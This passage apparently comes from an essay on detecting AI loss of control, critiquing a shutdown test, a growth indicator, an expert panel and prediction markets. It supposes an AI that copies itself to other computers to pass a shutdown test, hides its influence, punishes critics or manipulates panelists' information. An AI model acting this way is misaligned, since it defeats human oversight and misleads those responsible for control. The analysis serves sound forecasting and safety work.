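Even if all three questions work as intended, they detect lost control too late. The shutdown test fails only after people have lost the ability it tests. If inspectors repeated it every year from 2028 and published how long each shutdown took, a rise from ten minutes to ten hours might reveal a gradual loss of control while people could still respond. A sudden loss could still go unnoticed for up to a year.

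A capable system might also pass. If it had copied itself to other computers or expected to regain its position, it would have good reason to let the inspectors switch it off for an hour. The answers would then be no, yes, yes, as in quiet automation.

The growth question would not give early warning either. In one Metaculus forecast, world output first exceeds every earlier year's by 25% a median of about 3.4 years after AGI arrives. The range is from 1.6 years before AGI to 13.7 years after it.

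Whether a panel could report a loss of control would depend on how it happened. If companies and governments had handed over decisions gradually, panelists could probably say so freely, though they might disagree about whether control had really been lost. If a system had hidden its influence, panelists could vote freely but would have noticed nothing unusual to report. If the system could punish critics or change what panelists read, their vote might be worthless, and outsiders could not easily tell it from an honest one.

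LEAP's plan for a replacement panel solves the more ordinary problem of members losing interest, but someone independent still has to choose the new members and count their votes. Counting paper ballots in public would make tampering harder, but it wouldn't help if an AI system had already persuaded the panelists that all was well.

Prizes are also a poor incentive here. A forecaster who correctly predicts the robot boom can collect the winnings in 2041 and spend them, but one who correctly predicts lost control may not be paid, or may find that money no longer buys much of what matters. Traders therefore have little reason to bet on lost control even if they expect it, so prices in a prediction market would probably understate the chance of it.
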